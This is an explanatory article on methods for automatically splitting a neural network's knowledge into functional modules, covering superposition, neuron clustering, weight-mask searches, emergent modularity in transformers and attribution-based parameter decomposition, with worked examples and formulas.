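# Splitting a neural network's knowledge into functional parts automatically

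## What does it mean to split a network's knowledge into parts, and why try?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set automatically during training. Nobody decides which weight holds which piece of knowledge. A trained language model may continue a sentence in French, close a bracket in computer code and recall the boiling point of ethanol, and these abilities may share many of the same weights. Methods for splitting a network's knowledge try to divide the network into modules. A module is a set of weights or units that performs one function and that a person can study, remove or change with little effect on the other modules. The less a person has to specify beforehand, such as the number of modules or what each one is for, the more automatic the method is.

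The word "modularity" has no settled meaning. Sun and Guyon (2023) surveyed its uses in *Modularity in Deep Learning* and found that these share only the idea that a thing can be broken into smaller things. Different fields add their own requirements, such as limited dependence between the pieces, specialised functions, or the ability to swap one piece for another.

### Weights, activations and training

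A network works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset to each result and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one position in the layer's output list, and its activation is the value there for a given input. The layer uses the same weights for every input, so only the activations change. A layer with 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations for each input, which together form a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a particular pattern across the neurons.

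Most current language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass every token through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and copies information from them accordingly. The MLP block then processes each token separately, using weight matrices on either side of a nonlinear function. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

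Training starts from random weights. The training program compares the model's predictions with real text and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then computes the gradient, which shows which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. After many repetitions, the predictions are good. Nothing in this procedure keeps knowledge of French and knowledge of chemistry in separate weights. If changing a weight already used for French would also help with chemistry, the program changes it.

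The obvious candidates for parts are the neurons, attention heads and layers that engineers built into the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on these and finds it discouraging. Many single neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Whole layers look too coarse, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

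### Three colours in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features or computations than it has neurons or dimensions, so they share the same units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed superposition arising in small trained networks, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

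Suppose that a layer has two neurons and has to record the amounts of three colours. Give each colour its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations for a mixed colour are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. Reading a colour back means multiplying the two activations by the two numbers of that colour's direction, adding the products, and applying ReLU. Pure red produces the activations (1, 0). The sums are then 1 for red and −0.5 each for green and blue, and ReLU sets the negative ones to 0. Red and green together produce (0.5, 0.87), which gives sums of 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so after ReLU only red and green remain, at half their original amounts.

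The scheme breaks down when all three colours are present. Full red, green and blue add up to (0, 0), the same activations that no colour at all produces. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the activations (1/3, 0). If no input contains more than two of red, green and blue, each pair of activations corresponds to just one colour. This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs.

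The horizontal neuron's activation is the amount of red minus half the green and half the blue. The vertical neuron's is 0.87 times the difference between green and blue. Switching off the horizontal neuron deletes red, but it also reduces the readings for green and blue to three quarters of what they were. Switching off the vertical neuron leaves red intact but makes green and blue indistinguishable, because either of them now gives a reading of 0.25 for both. The colors' directions overlap, so erasing one weakens the others. Knowing red's exact direction would not help, because red already lies along the horizontal axis.

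Editing the weights separates the colours more cleanly than editing the activations. The matrix that turns colours into activations has one column for each colour, so setting red's column to zero removes red and leaves green and blue unchanged. This is much harder in a real network, because the inputs to the matrix are usually in superposition too and no column belongs to a single feature. Still, the example gives a reason to look for parts in the weights as well as in the activations.

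Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, letting it learn a direction for each feature, and varied how often the features were absent. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *d*, even though only *d* directions can be exactly at right angles.

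The number of features that can be active at once is still limited. In their mathematical model, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if the feature directions are well spread, a simple readout can identify any set of at most on the order of √*d* active features. Bad combinations are rare, so the limit is considerably higher for random sets. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this theory, adds that for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

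We don't know how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is a true account of what networks do or only a useful one. Some researchers also defend neurons, which may be better units than the toy examples suggest.

### Sparse wiring and separate jobs

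Even if single neurons make poor units, groups of them might make better ones, and one place to look for such groups is the wiring. A network has structural modularity when its connections are dense within groups and sparse between them, and functional modularity when each group does one job. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network in which the wiring mostly does not reveal what each group does.

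Their network had two groups of 100 neurons. Each group saw its own handwritten digit, and the network had to name one digit or the other depending on whether the two were both odd or both even. The groups therefore needed to exchange a single bit of information, and each could have specialised in recognising its own digit. Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually existed. They measured structural modularity with a standard score, *Q*, which compares the connections inside groups with what random wiring would give. For this network

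$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

so *Q* is 0 when every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 when the groups have no contact.

At *Q* = 0.35, with about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections, the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of Béna and Goodman's three measures, specialisation began to rise only above *Q* = 0.49, with about 1 per cent of the cross-connections left. The third measure rose earlier, but only slightly until *Q* passed 0.4. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a later version of the work, found the same pattern with groups of 25 neurons. It also found that wiring was one of several influences, with groups specialising more when neurons or connections were scarce and less when the two digits tended to match. These results come from toy networks and don't show how often large models behave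 this way, but they do show that function can't be read directly from a wiring diagram.

Two functions in a network can be partly separate even when they don't correspond to separate groups of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time, on 11 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. They then looked for a double dissociation between two of the tasks, in which damage to one part impairs only the first task and damage to another part impairs only the second. Neuroscientists use the same standard for brain injuries. In networks with a smooth nonlinear function called tanh, groups of neurons scored 0.00 on an index of double dissociation, and a search for better groups reached only 0.08. When Saha and colleagues rotated the activation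 space and divided it along the new axes, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. Networks with a different nonlinear function, softplus, already scored 0.59 neuron by neuron, so the separation in the tanh networks is real but moderate. The method also required someone to name the two tasks before the search began.

### Three tests of a good split

Most ways of checking a proposed split rely on ablation, which means switching off or scaling down part of a network to see how its output changes. For a language model, researchers often express the change as a KL divergence, which measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. If the intact model gives two possible next words probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the ablated model gives them 50 per cent each, the divergence is about 0.37.

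A part should be **sufficient** for its function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this by freezing a trained network and learning a mask, a list of yes-or-no decisions about which weights to keep. They trained the mask to preserve performance on one chosen task while discarding as many weights as possible. If the network still performs the task with only the remaining weights, those weights are sufficient for it. This is weak evidence on its own because, as Béna and Goodman point out, a search over masks can find subnetworks that perform well even inside a random, untrained network, so the search may explain part of the success. Before relying on masks, they checked that masks worked substantially better on their trained networks than on untrained ones.

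**Selective removal.** Removing a part should destroy its function and spare the others. Csordás and colleagues tested this by inverting the mask, which removes the chosen weights and keeps the rest. In one experiment, a recurrent network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. With the mask for one pair inverted, accuracy on that pair fell from 100 to 2 per cent, while accuracy on the other stayed at about 100. A feedforward network, which has no feedback connections, split less cleanly, with accuracy of 20 per cent on the targeted pair and 94 per cent on the other. The test works only for functions that use entirely separate weights. If two functions share some weights, removing everything that one uses will damage the other, even if the rest of the division is sensible.

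A decomposition should be **complete**, meaning that its parts together account for the whole network. Many decompositions fall short of this, including sparse dictionaries, which are wide auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a short list of active directions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers inserted a dictionary with 16 million directions into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had missed a good deal. Parameter decomposition writes a trained network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed for each input. It deals with the problem by requiring the parts to add up to the original weights.

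A decomposition can add up to the network's weights and still be worthless. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has a separate set of weights for every input in the training data. Each set gives the right output on its input and is the only part counted as in use there. One more part, never in use, makes the total equal the network's weights. Each part is sufficient for its input and the sum is exact, but the result is a lookup table that someone could build without examining how the network works.

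They propose a stricter form of selective removal. On any given input, ablating any combination of the unneeded parts, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. They call this property mechanistic faithfulness. The lookup table fails this test because its invented parts interfere with one another when some of them are left on together. It is unclear how strictly to apply the test, since Bushnaq and colleagues also describe a theoretical case in which applying it in full would reject a decomposition that most people would accept.

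### What a good split would be for

The most general reason to split a network into parts is to understand it. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering a network as a cycle of breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. A person can think about one part at a time, but the explanations then have to fit together. Suppose one set of parts explains the network's output on one sentence and another set explains its output on a second. If the split is mechanistically faithful, a network with both sets switched on will still give roughly the right output on both sentences. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that one could then, in principle, combine explanations of single sentences into an explanation of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model. Without mechanistic faithfulness, even many correct explanations of single sentences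 might not explain anything larger.

Editing and removing knowledge are more practical aims. An engineer may want to correct one fact in a model, or remove knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Sun and Guyon regard separable sub-tasks as a precondition for such editing, because changing one part of an inseparable task would cause damage elsewhere. The usual tools for modifying a model do not locate its knowledge. LoRA, for instance, is a form of fine-tuning (further training on new data) that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights, a rank-8 addition has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Training this addition can change the model's behaviour, but it does not identify which of the original weights produced the old behaviour.

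Methods for removing knowledge are usually compared with data filtering, which leaves the unwanted material out of the training data. Filtering requires training a separate model for each selection of material. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an alternative that puts knowledge of each restricted subject into its own small module during training, so that one model has several capability profiles.

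The remaining aim is to let a network keep learning without catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. This happens because the new training changes weights that the old abilities depend on. Csordás and colleagues note that modules with no weights in common would prevent it, since changing one module's weights could not affect another's function.

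However, separate modules cannot share what they have in common, which makes learning less efficient. For example, a single multiplier that handles every multiplication in a problem gets more practice than several that each handle one. Full isolation is useful for removing knowledge and protecting against forgetting, but efficient learning needs some overlap, and no general rule determines the right amount.

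### When to split, and what a person must supply

Some methods split a network after training, some shape the division during training, and some add modules as new tasks arrive. Methods also differ in how much human work they require.

| Method | When it splits the network | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight masks | After training | A task or set of examples for each part |
| Rotated subspaces | After training | The functions to separate, with task data or matched pairs of examples |
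| Parameter decomposition | After training | A limit on the number of parts and a penalty for using many at once; no labels |
| Mixture of experts (a learned router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks) | During training | The number of subnetworks and how many each token may use; no labels |
| Gradient routing (control over which weights may learn from which data) | During training | Labels for the data and a module for each label |
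| New modules for new tasks | As tasks arrive | Often, the point at which one task ends and the next begins |

A method that splits a finished network starts with one that already performs well, but it has to work with knowledge that training has mixed together. Building the division in from the start avoids some of this mixing. However, Sharkey and colleagues report that many attempts to train for interpretable activations reduced performance, and that superposition returned anyway.

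Researchers who label each part with a task in advance know what the part is for, but they find only the parts they thought to look for. A method without labels can find divisions that nobody anticipated, but someone must then work out what each part does, and there are sometimes thousands of them.

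## Do ordinary networks divide into modules on their own?

Ordinary networks divide into modules to a limited extent. Trained networks are often slightly more clustered than expected by chance, and researchers can often find weights that are necessary for one function but not another. But a network may also learn the same function twice when one copy would be enough. Most of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from networks far smaller than current language models. The findings also depend on whether researchers examine the connections between neurons or remove weights and test what the network can still do.

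### Clustering neurons by their connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection between neurons in neighbouring layers is a line. The strength of a line is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. They then looked for groups of neurons with strong lines inside the groups and weak lines between them, and scored each grouping by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

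$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here *W* is the total strength of the lines that leave group *X<sub>i</sub>*. The group's volume, *vol*, is found by adding up the strengths of every neuron's lines, so a line inside the group counts twice, once for each neuron it connects. A low n-cut means that the groups are well separated, with little of their line strength running between them.

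A small example network has two input neurons, A and B, and two output neurons, C and D. The weights are 4 from A to C, 4 from B to D, 1 from A to D and −1 from B to C. The absolute weights of each neuron's connections add up to 5, so any pair of neurons has a volume of 10.

- Grouping A with C and B with D leaves lines of total strength 2 between the groups. The n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4.
- Grouping A with D and B with C cuts both strong lines, and the n-cut is 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6.
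- Splitting off A alone gives 5/5 + 5/15 = 1.33, so the formula discourages groupings that merely peel away one neuron.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses the same definition, but *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) halves the sum, so 0.4 would become 0.2.

If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the line ends in it with probability proportional to the line's strength, the chance that the line leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups. For the best grouping above, this chance is 20 per cent.

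Finding the exact best grouping of a large network is not feasible, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering, which computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. The eigenvectors give each neuron coordinates that tend to place strongly connected neurons close together, and a standard algorithm then groups nearby neurons. Filan and colleagues had to choose the number of groups themselves, and they chose 12.

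A few large weights create some clustering wherever they fall, so a low n-cut doesn't show that training arranged the weights in clusters. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 times for most networks, and clustered every shuffled copy. In the four-neuron example, two-thirds of the possible shuffles put both large weights on the same neuron, and the best grouping then has an n-cut of about 1.10.

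### A small effect that comes and goes

The table shows some of their results. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs. Pruning removes most of the weights towards the end of training, dropout switches off random neurons during training, and L1 regularisation penalises large weights. Convolutional networks process images with small filters, and each point in their graphs is a whole filter channel.

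| Network and training | n-cut after training | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST, L1 and pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, pruning | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
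| Larger convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional network, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Plain MLPs were always more clustered than shuffled versions of themselves, but only slightly. Dividing the figures in the first row by 12, the number of groups, shows that about 84 per cent of the connection strength leaves the average group, against 85 per cent after shuffling. With dropout and pruning, the figure falls to 70 per cent, against 77 per cent after shuffling. In Béna and Goodman's two-group network, the groups showed little or no specialisation even when only about 15 per cent of the connections ran between them. Results for two groups and twelve are not strictly comparable, but when so much of the connection strength leaves the groups, there is little reason to expect them to do separate jobs.

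Six large image classifiers, which other researchers had trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, were each more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. The margins were again small. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffled copies averaged 4.185. Shuffling preserves the layout of the layers and the sizes of the weights, so most of ResNet-50's clustering must come from those two things.

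Clustering also depends on the number of groups. Filan and colleagues got similar results when they divided pruned MLPs into 4, 7, 10 or 12 groups. With two groups, none of the 40 networks they tested was significantly more clustered than shuffled versions of itself.

They also checked whether clustering is a side effect of adjusting weights. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which they failed to learn, ended up no more clustered than shuffled versions of themselves. When the set was small enough to memorise, at 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout became clustered, about as strongly as networks trained on digits. Clustering therefore accompanies learning, even when there is nothing meaningful to learn, and a cluster need not correspond to a function that a person would recognise.

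Tasks with separable parts gave mixed results. Networks that had to add two different digits shown side by side were more clustered relative to their shuffled versions than networks shown two digits of the same class, although their n-cuts were not consistently lower. Filan and colleagues also expected a mixture of two unrelated image sets to produce more clustering than either set alone, but it did not. Adding a penalty during training can increase clustering, but ordinary training does not include one.

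### Searching for the weights behind a function

Csordás and colleagues object to clustering neurons at all. Two functions can pass through the same neuron while using different weights to reach it, so a neuron is more like a wire than a part that computes something. Their weight masks start from a function instead, and the search for a mask has six steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
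2. Choose a subtask, for example only the addition problems from a mixture of addition and multiplication.
3. Give each weight *w<sub>i</sub>* an adjustable score *l<sub>i</sub>*. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(*l<sub>i</sub>*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*l<sub>i</sub>*</sup>), which starts at 0.9.
4. Draw a mask at random. For each weight, draw two numbers *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 1, and compute

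$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(l_i-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right).$$

   Keep the weight if *s<sub>i</sub>* is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(*l<sub>i</sub>*), and otherwise set it to zero.

5. Run the masked network on the subtask and adjust the scores to reduce

$$\text{loss on the subtask}+\alpha\sum_i l_i .$$

   The second term pushes every score down, so a weight survives only if the subtask needs it.

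6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, then keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

The mask only keeps or deletes weights, because scaling them by fractions might turn the network into one that computes something else. A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so the program calculates the gradient as if the network had used the smooth value *s<sub>i</sub>*. The constant α must also be chosen carefully, because too low a value keeps unnecessary weights and too high a value deletes essential ones. Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the full task and raise α until performance starts to fall, then lower α slightly.

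### Two operations, and one operation learned twice

In their first experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to add or multiply two numbers and output the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The researchers then learned one mask for each operation. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

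| Weights left in the network | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only those for addition | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| All except those for addition | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Only those for multiplication | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| All except those for multiplication | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each mask isolated weights that could do one operation but not the other, so the network had specialised to some degree. The operations were still far from separable. Deleting the addition weights from the feedforward network left multiplication partly working, but every other deletion ruined both operations. The two sets of weights overlapped most in the input and output layers, which both operations had to use.

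In the double-addition experiment, deleting the LSTM's weights for one pair of numbers spared its addition of the other pair. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs, so one adder in the middle layers could have served both, but the masks for the two pairs shared few weights. The separation was clean but wasteful, because the network had learned addition twice. The result was the same when the pairs were presented one after the other, which would have let the LSTM use a single adder for each in turn.

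Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are located than on whether the computations are similar. They suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse an adder, a network must bring different numbers to it in the same form and send the answers to different places. Ordinary networks have no separate mechanism for this, so the same weights must both move the data and transform it. Networks also reused few weights across a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. The same later layers could have served every task, but while spare weights remained, new tasks shared less than 20 per cent of their weights with earlier tasks.

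Failure to reuse a function matters most when a network must handle new combinations of familiar elements. The SCAN dataset tests this with commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues first trained networks on all kinds of commands, then learned a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands still demonstrated every rule for combining words. If the network applied general rules, the mask should have kept everything needed for "jump twice". Instead, accuracy on such combinations dropped sharply, and in the LSTM's output layer the mask had deleted almost half of the weights that produce "JUMP". Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations. A transformer trained on SCAN behaved similarly, and in a set of school mathematics problems,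 masks learned on easy examples did worse on hard ones that follow the same rules.

Image classifiers specialised more than Csordás and colleagues had expected of networks that supposedly rely on shared features. They trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which removed the weights that only the tenth class needed. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 per cent in a network with 110 layers, while the other classes suffered little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to label them as birds or ships, probably because all three often have blue backgrounds.

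### Steps inside a single task

A network might also divide one task into steps. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested this with puzzles that combine two rules. In one puzzle, the network sees four pictures, each of two shapes, and must pick the odd one out. In three, one shape is inside the other and touches it, while the fourth breaks at least one of these rules. The network could use separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or it could match each picture against a single template for the combination.

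Lepori and colleagues learned a mask for one rule at a time. They tested the resulting subnetwork on puzzles where the odd picture broke only that rule, and on puzzles where it broke only the other rule. If the network has separate detectors, the "inside" subnetwork should do well on the "inside" puzzles and badly on the "touching" ones. Deleting it from the full network should produce the opposite pattern.

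The test covered two image networks, ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, and BERT-Small, a language model with four layers. The image puzzles paired rules about whether shapes were inside one another, whether they touched, and how many there were. The language puzzles used grammatical agreement, such as a singular subject with a singular verb. This gave 16 combinations of network, task and rule. In all 16, the subnetwork did significantly better on its own rule than on the other. Deleting the subnetwork had a significantly different effect on the two rules in only 8.

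ResNet-50 separated both rules when the task combined "inside" with number. When the task combined "touching" with number, only deleting the "touching" weights was selective. BERT-Small separated its rules more consistently when it started from weights pretrained on general text. Pretraining did not clearly help with images.

These results are compatible with the failure to reuse functions. As Lepori and colleagues point out, the SCAN experiments did not test for a subnetwork that performs a general operation such as "repeat". A network may well have a separate part for a step in one task and still learn that step again for another task.

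### Does the search build what it finds?

A mask search can succeed even in an untrained network, as Béna and Goodman point out, so it could assemble a subnetwork that the trained network never used as a unit. When Lepori and colleagues tested networks with random weights, they still found subnetworks that followed one rule and not the other.

Deleting the subnetworks was more informative. In random ResNet-50s it reduced performance to chance on every task, and in random copies of BERT-Small it often damaged the wrong rule. But three of the six results for trained ResNet-50s did not differ significantly from those for random networks. These were the results for both rules in the inside-and-touching task and for the number rule in the number-and-touching task.

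The comparison also somewhat favored the trained networks. Lepori and colleagues tuned the settings for each search on those networks, based on how selectively deletion worked on a separate set of validation puzzles. They then used the same settings for the random networks without retuning them.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether masks change what a network computes. If they do, masked layers should no longer work with unmasked ones. Masking only the early or only the late layers caused just a small loss of accuracy in nearly every case. The exception was a very large feedforward network doing double addition with its early layers masked. The researchers also trained 100 pairs of masks, both masks in each pair for the same subtask in the same network. On average, the weights that both masks kept made up 93 per cent of the weights that either kept, so the search is fairly repeatable.

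The method might also have been unable to detect shared weights. To test this, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair in the double-addition network, so that the input to the middle layers no longer depended on which pair was used. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

One awkward result came from deleting a pair's weights from the middle layers while leaving the input and output layers intact. The network still scored around 90 per cent on both pairs. The researchers suggest that it contains several subnetworks that can each do the addition. If so, a mask finds one set of weights that is enough for the job, and deleting that set may leave others that also work.

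### Meanings, facts and tasks in pretrained transformers

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured what the MLP neurons of two pretrained language models respond to, rather than searching over masks. They used three families of yes-or-no tests, 576 in total: 529 on which of two senses a word had in a sentence; 39 on factual relations, with true statements mixed with false ones; and 8 on language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each test, they recorded each neuron's highest activation in every text and measured how well that number predicted the right answer.

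They then took the best 1 per cent of neurons in each layer for each test and compared the lists. Lists from the same family overlapped much more than lists from different families, while in untrained models the overlap was only about 1 per cent in both cases. The separation was incomplete because some neurons scored well on both facts and tasks, but the functions themselves may still be separate. Saha and colleagues later found separations in recurrent networks that appeared only after they rotated the activation space, and comparing individual neurons would miss any such separation here.

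Zhang and colleagues tested whether the specialised neurons gather in groups, using two kinds of grouping. Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, so its designers had already divided many of its layers into subnetworks called experts. T5 is an ordinary transformer, and Zhang and colleagues divided the neurons in each layer into 16 groups after training, using correlations between neurons and without changing the weights. T5 is therefore the better test of whether modules form without a built-in division.

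In both models, neurons for the same function tended to gather in the same groups. For Switch Transformer, the measure of concentration was 0.26 for facts, against 0.05 for random groupings of the same neurons. For word meanings the gap was smaller, at 0.35 against 0.23. Disturbing the 3 per cent of groups most tied to a function reduced performance on it almost to chance, and did more damage than disturbing the same number of individual specialised neurons. This suggests that the grouping itself matters. However, a person had to name each function before anyone could find its group.

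Zhang and colleagues also followed the models through training. The functions of the groups had largely settled after about 15 per cent of the training steps, while those of single neurons took until about 75 per cent. They infer that a coarse division of labour forms first in a transformer and the details then develop within it. If larger models develop in the same way, anyone who wants to influence the division would have to do so early in training.

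## How can a trained network's weights be decomposed into mechanisms?

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into a sum of parts, without anyone having to name a function in advance. Unlike the parts found by mask searches or by grouping neurons, these parts don't have to line up with individual weights or neurons. Researchers hope that each part will be a mechanism, a piece of computation that the network uses on some inputs but not on others.

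Three main versions of the method have appeared since January 2025. Each new version replaced something in the previous one that was unreliable or required too much computation. Much of the evidence comes from toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers believed they knew in advance. Only the latest version has decomposed a whole language model.

### Mechanisms as directions in weight space

A network's weights can be listed as a single vector, in a space with one dimension for each weight. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed looking for mechanisms in this space because training builds them there. For example, a network may store the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers, but they expect a single vector in weight space to hold it. Changing the weights along that vector would change the output on inputs that require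 the fact. On other inputs, we could subtract the whole vector from the weights and get the same output.

Unlike a yes-or-no mask on the weights, such a vector can include a small part of each of a thousand weights, and it can contain a negative number where the network's weight is positive, as long as other parts make up the difference.

The approach assumes that mechanisms combine by simple addition, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. This assumption holds approximately in their toy networks and is consistent with current theories of how networks compute in superposition. Whether it holds in large models is an empirical question.

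A good decomposition has to meet four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- On any input, ablating the unneeded parts in any combination leaves the output unchanged (mechanistic faithfulness).
- Each part is as simple as possible.

The last requirement is there because the whole network, taken as one big part, would satisfy most of the others without explaining anything.

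The simplest kind of part is a rank-one matrix. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can write, and a rank-one matrix has a single direction **v** that it reads from and a single direction **u** that it writes to:

$$(\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top)\,\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$$

A rank-one matrix **uv**ᵀ measures how far the input **x** points along **v** and outputs **u** scaled by that amount. In the example of three colours stored in two neurons, the matrix that turns colours into activations has two rows and three columns. It is the sum of three rank-one matrices, each holding one colour's column and zeros elsewhere. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition produce at most two parts here, because the matrix has rank two. Parameter decomposition allows more parts than the rank, so it can separate mechanisms that are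 in superposition.

### Two parts that cancel

A small example shows why the requirement says "in any combination". Take a network with a single weight matrix,

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\operatorname{diag}(2,3),$$

which doubles its first input and triples its second. The sensible split is diag(2, 0) plus diag(0, 3). But we can also add a spurious pair, *D* = diag(1, 0) and −*D*, and the four parts still add up to *W*. The table shows what happens on the input (1, 0).

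| Parts switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | (2, 0) |
| diag(2, 0) alone | (2, 0) |
| All except −*D* | (3, 0) |
| All except *D* | (1, 0) |
| All, with −*D* at half strength | (2.5, 0) |

If parts count as unneeded whenever we can remove all of them together, then *D* and −*D* are unneeded on every input. The four-part split therefore passes, although the network contains no mechanism that adds 1 to the first output and none that subtracts it again. On the input (1, 0), removing only one of the pair changes the output, so both count as needed under the stricter rule. This input then needs three parts, where the sensible split needs one, and the preference for few parts counts against the spurious pair. The lookup table that adds up to a network's weights passes the looser rule in the same way, on a larger scale.

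Nobody can run the strict test in full, because even twenty unneeded parts can be switched on and off in more than a million combinations, and there are infinitely many ways to switch parts off partially. The three methods differ mainly in what they do instead.

### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun and colleagues called their method attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It begins with a chosen number of parts, *C*, each as large as the network itself, and trains them as follows:

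1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Use the gradients to estimate how much removing each part would change the output. This estimate is the part's attribution.
3. Keep only the parts with the largest attributions, averaging *k* parts per input, and run the network with the sum of those parts as its weights.
4. Adjust the parts to reduce three losses, then repeat with another batch.

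For a part *P<sub>c</sub>* and a network with *d* outputs, the attribution is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\Big)^2}.$$

The expression in brackets multiplies the gradient of output *o* by the part's numbers and adds up the results. This sum is the expected change in that output if the gradient stayed constant. The rest of the formula combines the changes across outputs, ignoring their signs.

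The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all the parts. The minimality loss is the difference between the original output and the output from the selected parts alone. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also matched some of the activations inside the network, because the parts might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation. The simplicity loss penalises the rank of each part's weight matrices. Since rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient, APD instead penalises the sum of each matrix's singular values, each raised to a power below 1. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and this penalty tends to drive the weak ones to zero.

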